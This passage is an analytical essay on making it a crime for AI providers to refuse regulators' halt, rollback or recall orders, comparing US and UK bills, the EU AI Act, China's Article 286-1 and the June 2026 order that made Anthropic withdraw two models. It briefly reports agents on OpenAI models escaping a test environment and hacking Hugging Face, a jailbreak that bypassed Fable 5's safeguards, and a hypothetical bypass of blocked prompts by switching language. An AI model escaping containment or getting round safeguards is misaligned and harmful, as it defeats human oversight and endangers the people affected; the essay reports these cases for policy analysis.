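# Making it a crime for AI providers to refuse a regulator's halt or recall order

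## What these orders are and how refusing one becomes a crime

A refusal offence is a crime whose central element is failing to obey a regulator's order after receiving it. Governments have long used such offences in workplace and food safety, and legislators are now considering them for artificial intelligence. The orders require a provider, meaning the company that develops an AI model or offers it to others, to stop training or running the model, return to an earlier version, or take the model back from people who have it. The consequences of disobeying depend on the statute behind the order. The regulator may have no further power, or it may be able to fine the company or ask a judge to compel it to obey. Under some laws, prosecutors can charge the company and its managers.

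In the United States, much of this law exists only in draft. *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found no mechanism in the US statutes it covered for halting a deployed model that is causing harm. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, three proposals for emergency shutdown powers, from California and from Congress, had not become law as of 23 November 2026.

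### Halt, rollback and recall

A halt order requires a provider to stop training, running or offering a model, for a time or until further notice. A rollback order requires the provider to replace a model with an earlier version. A recall order requires the provider to take a model back from those who already have it, or disable it for them. How much work each order involves depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because whoever holds them can run the model.

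A hosted model runs on computers its provider controls, and users send it requests without ever holding the weights. The provider would therefore carry out all three orders on its own systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Ted Lieu in the US House of Representatives, would require a provider to be able to stop inference (the computation by which a trained model answers a request), end user access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The bill also mentions moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, which is a rollback. Returning to an earlier version is possible only if the provider has kept the old weights and the software that served them. Recalling a purely hosted model is hardly different from halting it, since users have nothing to hand back. The exception is any copy the provider has placed on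 the servers of a partner or a large customer.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. A halt order can require its provider to stop training a successor, close its own service and take down the download page, but copies on other people's machines will keep working. For a rollback, the provider can only publish the older version and ask people to use it. Recalling a model whose weights are already public would require every holder to delete them, and the provider usually cannot make them do so. It is hard to justify criminally punishing a company for failing to do something it could not do.

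Orders can also be partial. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July, the government could limit an order to certain people, purposes or channels of access, or to times when certain safeguards are absent. Unless the order says otherwise, it would also cover any version made by altering the model's weights, and any later model whose training relies substantially on the original's outputs. Without such a rule, a provider could technically comply and then relaunch the same model, slightly retrained, under a new name.

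### From duty to order to crime

To win a conviction for a refusal offence, prosecutors have to prove that the law placed a duty on the company, that a regulator gave it a specific order, and that it knew of the order but did not carry it out in time. Some statutes also require proof that harm resulted. Cheng (程, 2026), in *论信息网络安全管理义务的刑法评价及类型化展开*, analyses China's Article 286-1 in roughly this way, but adds that the correction must have been feasible for the company and that the serious consequence must be connected to the breach of duty, so a bad outcome somewhere on the platform is not enough.

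The FRONTIER Act would create an offence, written for AI, of refusing an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order on finding that the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The list includes helping with a biological weapon and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

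The order must name the developer and the model, describe the conduct that creates the risk, and set out the restrictions, a timeline for compliance and the criteria for lifting the order. If a corrective step would remove the danger, the order must describe it. The order takes effect when the Secretary serves it. Anyone bound by it who then "willfully" violates it, or willfully directs a violation, faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. In US criminal law, "willfully" usually means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, and a served order with a deadline makes that knowledge much easier to prove.

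The American bill omits two elements of Cheng's account. Prosecutors would not have to show that any harm resulted, which makes sense because the power is meant to prevent harm. The Secretary also would not have to find that the developer had broken an earlier duty, because the risk alone would be enough to justify an order. The developer's only relevant duty would be to obey the order, which weakens one of the main justifications for refusal offences.

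### Other ways to punish a provider

A legislature could instead punish the original failure, without first requiring an order. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe 2026) proposes such an offence. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a set threshold. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe's leading example is from July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. A refusal offence would not have applied, because nobody had ordered OpenAI to do anything before the attack. Cheng reports a similar complaint from Chinese scholars, that if the regulator is slow to act, a company can neglect its duties for years and cause serious harm without committing the crime.

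Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would go further, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violating a ban on superintelligent AI or a pause on advanced development. Its definition of the banned technology includes a system that "can easily be modified" to match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A developer would have to judge whether its model fits that definition, and would find out for certain only at trial.

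A civil penalty is a sum that an agency or court makes a company pay without a criminal conviction. It is easier to impose than a criminal sentence and sends nobody to prison. The AI Kill Switch Act relies on civil penalties alone, of up to $20 million for each day a provider violates an order. The European Union's AI Act likewise relies only on non-criminal fines. Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and Article 101 caps the fine for ignoring the request at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

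These sums can exceed the criminal fines. The FRONTIER Act also has a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day of violation, so a month of refusal could cost a company $300 million before any prosecution. A criminal fine of $1 million per violation adds little to that. The criminal charge mainly adds prison for individuals and the consequences of a conviction, which Slabe lists as public condemnation, court orders that can withdraw a model, and probation under which the company must build and maintain a compliance programme.

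When refusal is punished as contempt of court, the regulator must first ask a court for an order, and a judge decides whether the legal ground for it exists. A company that disobeys is then defying the court, which can impose fines or jail individuals until they comply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that takes this approach. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington, DC could halt a frontier model only if there were an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Those thresholds are close to the FRONTIER Act's, and the two bills differ mainly in who decides that a model has crossed them.

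The FRONTIER Act also involves a judge, but later and with less to decide. If a developer has violated an emergency order or is about to, the Attorney General can sue, and the court must issue an injunction or similar order requiring compliance. The government would not have to show irreparable harm, which an injunction normally requires, and the developer could not use the case to challenge the validity of a final order.

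A British proposal depends less on the provider's cooperation. Sobel's amendment to a cybersecurity bill, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would let ministers direct the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems in them. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026. The offence it would create is a data centre operator's failure to meet preparation requirements, such as installing shutdown equipment or running emergency exercises. If ministers reasonably believed that an operator was committing this offence or was about to, they could receive the power to close the premises themselves and turn off the systems. The operator could apply to the High Court for relief, including compensation.

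### Is it fair to punish the refusal?

The main argument for the two-step structure concerns fair warning. Cornford (2012), in *Criminalising Anti-Social Behaviour*, makes it about the British Anti-Social Behaviour Order, which a court could impose on someone whose conduct had caused others harassment, alarm or distress. Breaching the order was a crime carrying up to five years in prison. Cornford starts from the familiar choice in criminal law between concrete rules and abstract standards. A concrete rule such as a speed limit is easy to follow, but it covers some people who did nothing dangerous and misses others who did. An abstract standard such as "dangerous driving" describes the wrong accurately but leaves people unsure where the line is. AI legislation involves the same choice between a computing threshold, which is precise but only loosely related to danger, and a phrase like "catastrophic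 risk".

Cornford proposes that the statute set an abstract standard, with no criminal liability until an official has applied it to a particular person in specific terms. That person then knows what will count as a crime, and an honest mistake about the standard leads to an order rather than a conviction. Cheng makes a similar argument about network companies, which often cannot tell from general rules how much the law expects of them.

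The main argument against this structure is that whoever writes the order in effect writes a criminal rule for one company. APDIGH's *Vague Offenses Enable Arbitrary Enforcement* makes this argument against a cybersecurity amendment bill that would impose up to five years in prison for knowingly failing to comply with an authority's directives. It objects that businesses could not know in advance what is criminal, because the authority can change its directives, and that the same body would investigate and prosecute. Cornford discusses a related criticism, that such offences punish mere defiance, and replies that the order only spells out a duty the person already had. This reply works only if the order forbids nothing beyond repeats of the original wrong and the hearing that produces it has proper procedural protections. Even then, Cornford worries about the power this gives magistrates,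 but prefers courts to "unaccountable enforcement agencies".

This worry has more force for AI, where the orders mostly come from agencies. The FRONTIER Act meets it in part. The Secretary must give reasons, and a developer that asks within ten days gets a hearing, where the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. But a provisional order can last up to 45 days, during which willful violation is already a crime and courts may review the order only on constitutional grounds. Cornford's reply to the defiance objection does not apply either, because the order need not rest on any earlier breach. The case for the bill would have to rely on a plainer argument, that the danger is grave enough to justify obeying first and arguing afterwards. That argument may well be right for a model about to help someone build a weapon, but it is less convincing when competent engineers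 disagree about the risk.

### Making managers answer for it

Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, so the executives who decided to refuse may lose little. If the model earns more each day than the penalty costs, refusing can be profitable. For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, a $1 million criminal fine is 0.02 percent of revenue. A company cannot serve a manager's prison sentence, however, and the people who risk prison are the ones who can have the model switched off.

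Slabe cites two precedents for holding senior officers responsible, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the US Supreme Court upheld convictions of executives for violations their employees had committed. An executive could be convicted without taking part in the violation or knowing about it, unless he showed that he was powerless to prevent it. The FRONTIER Act is narrower because it covers only people who act willfully. In Britain, Baroness Morgan of Cotes and Baroness Kidron have proposed an amendment to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* that would make senior executives liable if a company's failure happened with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect.

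To decide who is responsible, Cheng usefully asks what carrying out the order would have required. If it required changes to the company's rules, technical set-up or budget, responsibility belongs with the company and the managers directly in charge. An employee should answer only for steps he had the authority and tools to take. An engineer who can redirect traffic to an older model in minutes may still have no authority to withdraw the company's main product.

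The drawback is that a manager who fears prison has a strong reason to do more than the order requires. Doing too little could mean a criminal record, while the harm from doing too much falls on customers and shareholders. Managers may therefore shut down a whole service when the regulator objected to one use of it, or obey a doubtful order instead of challenging it in court. Providers can also go further than an order requires for technical reasons. Anthropic cut off every customer in June 2026 after the US government told it to bar foreign nationals from two models, because, as Lawfare explained, it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Personal liability would make overcompliance more likely, especially where an order is vague or the provider's controls are crude.

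Whether a halt, rollback or recall order is enforceable in practice turns on five questions:

1. Who may give the order, and on what ground? An agency that can act on its own finding of risk is faster than one that must first prove a breach or persuade a judge, and it is also easier to misuse.
2. What does refusal cost, and who pays? The answer may be a civil penalty, a criminal fine, prison for managers, or nothing.
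3. What proves obedience? Someone has to produce a compliance record, meaning a log, report or sworn statement that shows whether and when the provider carried out the order.
4. How can the provider contest the order? It may be able to obtain a stay, which suspends the order while a challenge is decided. It may also be able to bring a collateral challenge, arguing in defence to punishment that the order was unlawful all along.
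5. Does the order achieve its purpose? A provider can comply fully and leave the danger where it was, if other people already hold the weights.

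## China's Article 286-1

Since 1 November 2015, Article 286-1 of China's Criminal Law has made it an offence for internet companies to refuse to perform the duty to manage information network security. The legislature added the article in the Ninth Amendment to cover websites, telecoms carriers and online platforms, well before chatbots were in general use. Courts have since applied it to a man who rented out censorship-evasion software, a phone company manager and the operators of a gambling site.

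### The elements of the offence

Article 286-1 covers a "network service provider" that fails to perform a network security duty set by laws or administrative regulations, is ordered by a regulator to take corrective measures, and refuses to take them. The offense also requires one of four conditions: illegal information spread widely, user information leaked with serious consequences, evidence in a criminal case was lost in serious circumstances, or there were "other serious circumstances".

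The Article does not list the duties. Chinese lawyers call such a provision a blank clause because judges have to fill it in from other legislation. They can use only laws passed by the national legislature or its standing committee and administrative regulations issued by the State Council (China's cabinet), not rules issued by a single ministry. *On the Information Network Security Management Obligations of Network Service Providers* (Zou, 2020) argues that, even among the duties in those sources, judges should count only the ones that serve the purpose of the offence. Without that limit, failing to perform even a trivial administrative duty could become a crime once an official had ordered it.

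The Article does not define a network service provider either. Wang Huawei (2016), in a comparative study of providers' criminal liability, attributes much of the uncertainty to that gap. German and EU law distinguish between companies that supply content, provide access, cache data or store it, and limit each group's liability differently. Cheng doubts that this would work for a large platform, which does several of these things.

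An individual faces up to three years in prison, a shorter term of criminal detention, or public surveillance, a supervised sentence served in the community. The court can add a fine or impose only a fine. A company pays a fine, and the Article sets no maximum. The managers directly in charge and other directly responsible staff face the same penalties as individual offenders. If the conduct also amounts to another crime, the court must convict and sentence under whichever provision carries the heavier penalty.

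The criminal fine may add little to what the company has already paid. In a study of data security law, Wang Xiaojing and Dai Guangsheng (2026) point out that an earlier administrative fine counts towards a later criminal one. They also find that in personal data cases the criminal fine can be smaller than the administrative one. Someone who made 5,000 yuan from illegal data processing would typically face a criminal fine of 5,000 to 25,000 yuan, whereas the administrative fine for refusing to correct the same conduct can reach 1 million yuan. As with the American bills, the criminal charge matters mostly because it can lead to prison.

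### What the 2019 interpretation adds

In October 2019 the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution service, issued a joint interpretation that courts follow when applying the offence. It took effect on 1 November 2019, according to China Justice Observer's *Interpretation on Several Issues concerning the Application of Laws in Handling Criminal Cases* (2019). The Supreme People's Court's *Judicial interpretations on several information networks-related crimes issued* (2019) explains that one purpose of the interpretation was to specify which providers the offence covers.

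Article 1 of the interpretation covers companies and individuals that provide any of three groups of services. The first is technical infrastructure, such as network access, computing, storage and transmission. The second is online applications, such as search engines, messaging, payments, games, livestreaming and app stores. The third is public services delivered over networks, such as banking and hospital services.

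The order must come from a body that laws or administrative regulations have made responsible for network security, such as the cyberspace, telecoms or police authorities. It must also be in writing, as a rectification notice or another official document. Chinese regulators often begin by summoning a company's managers for an "interview", a power that Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law gives to authorities at provincial level and above. An interview puts pressure on the company, but it cannot support a prosecution under Article 286-1 unless the regulator also issues a written order.

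Failing to do what an order required does not automatically count as refusal. As Cheng quotes the rule, courts must consider together whether the order had a basis in laws or administrative regulations, whether the measures and deadline were clear and reasonable, and whether the provider was able to take the measures. A defendant can therefore argue at trial that the order was unlawful, so the offence itself includes a form of collateral challenge. This protection is limited because no single factor is decisive. A company can also ask for administrative review of the order or sue the agency, but neither step automatically suspends the order, so it is safer to obey while the challenge is pending.

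The interpretation also gives each of the four consequences a threshold. The main ones are:

| Consequence | What is enough |
|---|---|
| Illegal information spreads widely | 200 illegal videos, 2,000 other illegal items, distribution to 2,000 user accounts, or 50,000 actual clicks |
| User information leaks | 500 items of location, message content, credit or property data; 5,000 items such as health or transaction data; 50,000 items of other user data; or a resulting death or serious injury |
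| Criminal evidence is lost | Evidence of national security, terrorist, organised or corruption crime; evidence of any crime likely to bring five years or more in prison; or repeated losses |
| Other serious circumstances | No logs kept, or no identity checks made, for the great majority of users; refusal after several orders within two years; a service used mainly for crime; or a service used for a cyberattack that seriously disrupts daily life or production |

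Xinhua's *clarified rules on handling online information crime to take effect* (2019) reported that providers could now face jail and highlighted the two lower figures for leaks. Those figures are low for any large service. A chatbot with tens of millions of users could also pass the figure for illegal items in minutes if a safeguard failed. For a provider of that size, the consequence requirement therefore excludes very few cases, and liability depends almost entirely on whether the regulator issued an order and the provider refused it.

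Two of the catch-all circumstances require no outside harm. The first applies when a provider refuses to comply after several orders within two years, which brings the Chinese offence close to punishing disobedience alone. The second applies when a provider keeps no logs for most of its users despite an order to do so, even if nobody has misused the service. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months, and the threat of prosecution gives them a much stronger incentive to do so than a fine for failing to keep them.

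Repeated refusal may be hard to prove. Wang Xiaojing and Dai Guangsheng report that Chinese agencies and criminal justice bodies keep separate records and have no complete system for sharing them, so investigators struggle to check whether someone has been punished before. Investigators would have the same problem counting past orders from several regulators.

### Three judgments

In the simplest case, a court in Shanghai's Pudong district convicted Hu. As Cheng recounts the judgment, Hu rented servers inside and outside China from July 2015 and used them to run proxy software, which he leased to more than 2,000 users who wanted to reach foreign websites. Police called him in twice, in March and June 2016, and told him to stop. On 20 October they issued a formal penalty, ordering him to disconnect, fining him and confiscating his earnings. He went on leasing the software until 30 December.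 When the police later telephoned, he came in, confessed, gave up all his earnings and paid his expected fine in advance.

Hu could not plausibly have claimed that he misunderstood the order or was unable to obey it, because he only had to switch off a service he controlled. The provider of a hosted model would be in a similar position. The serious consequence is harder to identify. Nothing in the account suggests a leak or lost evidence. Cheng describes the harm as making it harder for the authorities to monitor, block and trace internet traffic. That weakened the state's control over what people could read.

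Prosecutors could convict people who sold such software even if they had not refused an order. *Man In Shanghai Gets Three-Year Sentence For Selling VPNs* (Feng, 2018) reports that prosecutors charged a Shanghai engineer named Dai, who had hundreds of customers, with offering tools to invade and control computer systems. He received three years in prison, with three years' probation. Dui Hua (2019), a human rights group, describes the case of Lu Bo in Henan province, whose company had 2,499 users, about as many as Hu had. Lu received 39 months, more than Article 286-1 allows. Hu received several warnings and faced a lower maximum sentence only because the authorities chose to use the two-step procedure.

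The second judgment concerns Yuante, a Beijing telecoms company. In 2016 the regulator penalised the company for breaking the rules on registering phone users under their real names, and ordered it to correct the problem immediately. In 2017 the industry ministry twice criticised its real-name registration in official notices and required changes. In September 2018 Li, a senior operations manager, let a business customer choose from 30,000 to 40,000 recycled SIM cards, with numbers that had belonged to earlier subscribers, and had the chosen cards made and issued. The customer registered them improperly and resold them to people who used the old numbers to take over the previous owners' WeChat accounts. A court in Kunming found that Li was responsible for checking how customers used these cards, and convicted him of the refusal offence.

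The third case concerned Chenlong, a platform that offered simple games such as five-in-a-row, played with virtual coins. Traders known as "silver merchants" bought and sold the coins for real money, which turned the games into gambling. Regulators ordered Chenlong to ban user signatures that advertised this trade in code and to stop disguised transfers of coins between accounts, but it made no effective changes. A court in Nanchang decided that the operators had committed the crimes of running a gambling house, refusing to perform network security duties and assisting online crime. It punished them for the gambling offence, the heaviest of the three, rather than for the refusal.

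Chenlong's lawyers argued that their clients were guilty only of the refusal offence. Cheng rejects this argument because the platform's own rules and payment systems made the gambling possible, regardless of what the regulator had written. Without the rule on heavier crimes, the operators could have benefited from receiving a regulator's letter, since they could have been convicted of an offence with a three-year maximum instead of a more serious one. A refusal offence for AI would need the same rule, so that a provider that knowingly helped customers commit fraud could not plead guilty only to disobeying the regulator.

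### How closely must the refusal match the order?

The orders Yuante received do not closely match the conduct in its case. The earlier orders were mainly about real-name registration, while Li's wrongdoing was letting a customer pick through old phone numbers and resell them. Two years also passed between the first order and the release of the cards, and Yuante may have corrected some of its original failures in that time. Cheng notes that the public documents do not fully describe what the regulators required.

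If only disobeying the exact words of the order counted as refusal, Li would have a good defence, since nobody had told Yuante to stop recycling cards this way. Companies could then escape any order by reaching the same result by slightly different means. If a court instead treated any later breach of network security law as a refusal, the order would give no useful warning. A company once told to fix its identity checks could be prosecuted for failing to delete a video.

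Cheng proposes a test between these two, based on the type of risk. A company has refused to correct if the order identified a kind of danger clearly enough and the company kept that danger going or made it worse. Failing to perform a duty the order never mentioned does not count, even if that duty and the one in the order both concern network security. On this view Li's conviction stands, because the orders had warned Yuante about phone numbers held by people whose identity nobody had properly checked, and the recycled cards added to that danger.

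This is a sensible reading of the case, but it weakens the fair-warning argument for refusal offences, because a judge still has to decide, after the harm has happened, how broadly to describe the danger. "Misuse of SIM cards" covers Li's conduct easily, while "failure to check subscribers' identity documents" covers it less well.

The same difficulty would arise with AI models. Suppose a regulator orders a provider to stop its model from giving instructions for a particular nerve agent. The provider blocks the prompts listed in the order, but users later get the same instructions by asking in another language. The provider has obeyed a literal reading of the order, but under Cheng's test it may still have refused. It would have a defence if it had made a real effort and no known safeguard was reliable. A regulator can avoid much of this dispute by ordering an action that is easy to observe,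 such as taking the model offline until it passes a named test.

### Why scholars call it a zombie clause

Chinese scholars call Article 286-1 a "zombie clause" because it is in force but prosecutors seldom use it. Cheng repeats the label, citing articles from 2020 and 2022. Wang Xiaojing and Dai Guangsheng agree that prosecutors use it less than the two other online offences the 2015 amendment created. Neither Cheng nor Wang and Dai count the convictions, so it is unclear how rare they are.

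Wang and Dai attribute the offence's rarity to the order in which China passed its laws. The offence was created in 2015, but the Cybersecurity Law, which spells out many of the duties, took effect only in June 2017. For the first year and a half, prosecutors had to look for duties in older rules, which in Hu's case were rules on international internet connections. The delay cannot explain why the offence stayed rare after 2017. Cheng's explanation is that the Cybersecurity Law's duties are general instructions for managing risk, and it is hard to establish from an instruction to take "necessary measures" precisely what a defendant should have done.

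Regulators also have strong penalties of their own, so they need the criminal courts less than the existence of the offence suggests. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an operator that fails to remove prohibited information faces an order to correct this and possibly a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. If it refuses, the fine rises to 500,000 to 2 million yuan, and responsible individuals are fined up to 200,000 yuan. The regulator can then also suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke the company's licence. If the consequences are exceptionally severe, the maximum fine is 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. A large AI company could easily afford that fine, but it could not operate in China without its licence.

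The most serious cases also tend to fall outside the refusal offence, because when a platform has actively taken part in a crime, as Chenlong did, the heavier offence applies instead. The refusal offence is left with cases in which a passive company ignored a proper written order, passed a threshold and committed no heavier offence.

Few convictions could also mean that the offence works. If companies obey almost every order because managers fear prison, there will be few refusals to prosecute. Only the number of orders and the share that companies obeyed could show whether the offence deters refusals or prosecutors ignore it. The three judgments cannot, because a case reaches a criminal court only after a company has disobeyed an order. The authorities still planned to use the offence in September 2023, when Zhou Jiahai of the Supreme People's Court's research office listed it among the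 crimes that would apply under new national guidance on online abuse.

### When the order replaces the duty

Cheng's main complaint is that courts examine too little when they do apply the offence. They tend to treat whatever the regulator's document required as the legal duty, and any failure to do it as the refusal, so the agency in effect decides the case when it writes the order. Judges then skip questions that a criminal conviction should depend on, such as whether the law imposed that duty on the company, whether obeying would have reduced the danger, and who in the company could have acted.

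Cheng argues that an order only reminds a company of a duty it already has, turns that duty into specific tasks, and supplies evidence about whether the company could perform them; it cannot create a criminal duty. On this view, a court should not convict if the required measures were technically impossible or their cost was plainly out of proportion. This account answers the objection that refusal offences punish mere defiance, but it rests on only a few judgments, and Cheng does not show how often courts skip these questions.

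According to Cheng, Li Bencan raised the opposite worry in 2017, that without an order there is no crime, however serious the harm. This worry applies to a case from August 2018, in which a driver for the ride-hailing company Didi robbed, raped and killed a passenger in the city of Yueqing. Another passenger had complained about the same driver the day before, and Didi later admitted that it had not responded in time. The authorities ordered Didi to overhaul its safety management only after the killing. On those facts, Didi had no earlier order to refuse, so Article 286-1 could not apply to its failure to act on the complaint.

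Dropping the order requirement would solve that problem, but companies would lose the fair warning that an order gives them. Cheng would keep the requirement and have judges examine the basis for the order more closely. This seems right for AI too, provided that other offences cover grave harm before any order. Closer scrutiny at trial need not delay the response to an emergency, because the trial comes after the provider has obeyed or refused. It would mainly affect how confidently a provider could ignore a poorly supported order.

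### Does the offence cover providers of generative AI?

None of the three judgments involved an AI model. But a company that offers a chatbot to the public in China very probably counts as a network service provider, because the interpretation's lists of services are open-ended and already include computing, search and publishing information. A laboratory that trains a model and does not offer it to anyone is not obviously providing a network service, so an order to stop a training run would be difficult to enforce through Article 286-1. Publishing a model's weights for download is an intermediate case, because the download page is a service but the model then runs on other people's machines.

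Finding a duty that the provider could breach is harder. China's most specific rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, correct the problem by steps such as further training the model, and report to the authorities. If existing laws set no penalty and the provider refuses an order to correct, regulators can order it to suspend the service, which is a halt order. The Measures do not apply to organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China.

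The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the Measures with six other departments, so they are ministry rules. Article 286-1 requires a duty set by a law or an administrative regulation. Wang Xiaojing and Dai Guangsheng defend a similar limit for personal data crimes, where the statutory wording is "state provisions", and argue that ministry rules cannot widen a criminal offence. If courts apply the same reasoning to Article 286-1, breaking the Measures and then refusing to correct the breach would not be enough for a conviction. Prosecutors would have to find a matching duty in a law or an administrative regulation.

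The Cybersecurity Law supplies some of the duties that Article 286-1 enforces. Its October 2025 amendments, in force since 1 January 2026, added an article on AI, but that article sets tasks for the state, such as supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring, and imposes no specific duties on providers. The law's older general duties are more useful to a prosecutor. In CSET's translation, providers of network products and services must immediately fix security defects they discover, and network operators must respond to incidents and keep logs. Article 49 requires operators to remove prohibited information "published by their users", which fits a social network better than a chatbot that writes the text itself. Article 52 is broader because it lets the authorities require an operator to stop transmitting prohibited information, regardless of who wrote it. Administrative regulations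 are also a source of duties under Article 286-1, and the State Council's Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force since January 2025, require generative AI providers to manage the security of their training data.

A provider that refused an order to stop its chatbot from producing banned political content could therefore commit the offence under existing law. The case for prosecution would be weaker if the order concerned a model's general ability to deceive its users or act without permission, because no qualifying duty clearly covers that danger.

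The Ministry of Public Security's draft *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law* (2026) would fill part of the gap. Its Article 42 would require AI service providers to detect, prevent and block the use of their services for crime or for generating malicious code in bulk, to keep records, and to report to the police. Companies would also have to assess the risk of crime before launching new technology. Refusing an order to correct a breach of these duties could then support a charge under Article 286-1, because the duties would come from a law. The draft does not mention Article 286-1 and says only that violations amounting to a crime lead to criminal liability. The ministry released the draft for comment in January 2026 without a starting date, and it will become law only if the national legislature or its standing committee passes it.

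The draft also sets its own penalties for providers that neglect their crime prevention duties. They could receive an order to correct, a warning or a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. In serious cases the fine could reach 5 million yuan, and regulators could suspend or close the service. Managers of foreign providers are usually out of reach of Chinese police, but the draft would let the internet regulator block a foreign service that supports online crime, which doesn't require the company's cooperation.

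Cheng's classification of duties suggests how a court might approach an AI company. Cheng gives the strongest duties to platforms whose design creates a new danger or greatly increases an existing one, because they control the rules and systems that sustain the danger. A provider that decides how a model is trained, which tools it can use and who has access fits this description well. A company that only rented out computing power would have a weaker duty, unless it knew what its customer was doing.

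### What an AI halt order could borrow

The most useful part for other countries is the test of whether an order was lawful, clear and feasible. An order to "make the model safe" within a day would fail because no engineer could tell when the work was finished. An order to close a hosted model to all users by noon on Friday would pass. An order to recall every copy of an open-weight model would fail for copies the provider does not control, though the provider could still be guilty of leaving its own download page open. A legislature could improve on the Chinese version by requiring all three conditions, so that a judge could not excuse an unlawful order because it was clear and easy to follow.

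Cheng also gives an example of how to divide an order. A regulator learns that children are being tricked into spending large sums on livestreams. The platform must improve its age checks and spending limits by a deadline, while the manager of the livestreaming business has 24 hours to take down the streams, freeze the accounts, preserve the logs and submit a report. The manager can do these urgent tasks alone only if the platform has already supplied the necessary tools and authority. A halt order for AI could be split similarly. Someone with the right access can close a model to users in hours, but rebuilding its safeguards may take months and depends on decisions by the board. The report and preserved logs would also give the regulator a compliance record from the first day.

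The four consequences are poorly suited to halt orders for dangerous models. China wrote them for leaks and illegal content, where harm builds up in items that a court can count, whereas a halt order is meant to work before any harm occurs. A provider that ignored one such order would often commit no crime under Article 286-1 if no harm followed. Refusing several orders within two years can also be a crime, but this is too slow for an emergency. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem because it requires no proof of harm.

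Other parts depend on Chinese institutions. The Chinese police, who investigate most crimes, can order a company to correct a breach and then investigate its refusal to comply. Regulators can also threaten to close an app or cancel a business licence long before a prosecutor is involved. Where agencies lack these powers, or have to defend each use of them in court, they would rely more on the criminal offence than Chinese agencies do, so its low use in China is a poor guide to how often prosecutors elsewhere would need it.

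Hu would probably have failed every part of the lawfulness test, because the order to disconnect him had a legal basis, he understood it, and he could have obeyed it within minutes. The test would not have let him argue that the government should not have been stopping people from reading foreign websites. The draft law would extend the same policy by banning tools and services that help others reach foreign information the authorities have blocked, with fines of up to ten times the seller's illegal earnings. An AI statute that lets regulators halt a model for spreading "illegal information" could be used for censorship just as easily, even if regulators followed fair procedure in each case. To prevent this, the statute has to include a narrow list of the dangers that can justify an order.

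## The US order to Anthropic in June 2026

The US government has already made an AI provider withdraw two models under threat of prison. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, then its most powerful models. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that night. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

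### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with dangerous hacking. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

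The government's view changed after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. According to Herrera and Nolan, he added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading developers' models.

Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes three calls on Friday 12 June between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about half a dozen senior officials. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and did not open up the model's wider abilities. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that he asked for more time and information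 but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and it cites a White House official who says the controls came only after hours of "begging". An Anthropic source gave Axios a different account, in which the government called at 1 pm, allowed 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and gave no further details.

The models were still online when the 90 minutes ended. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 pm it had taken both models offline. Amodei realised that the letter effectively required Anthropic to do this, and he called Lutnick that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

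### How an export letter stopped a model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sends these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. The Anthropic letter was far broader, covering transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

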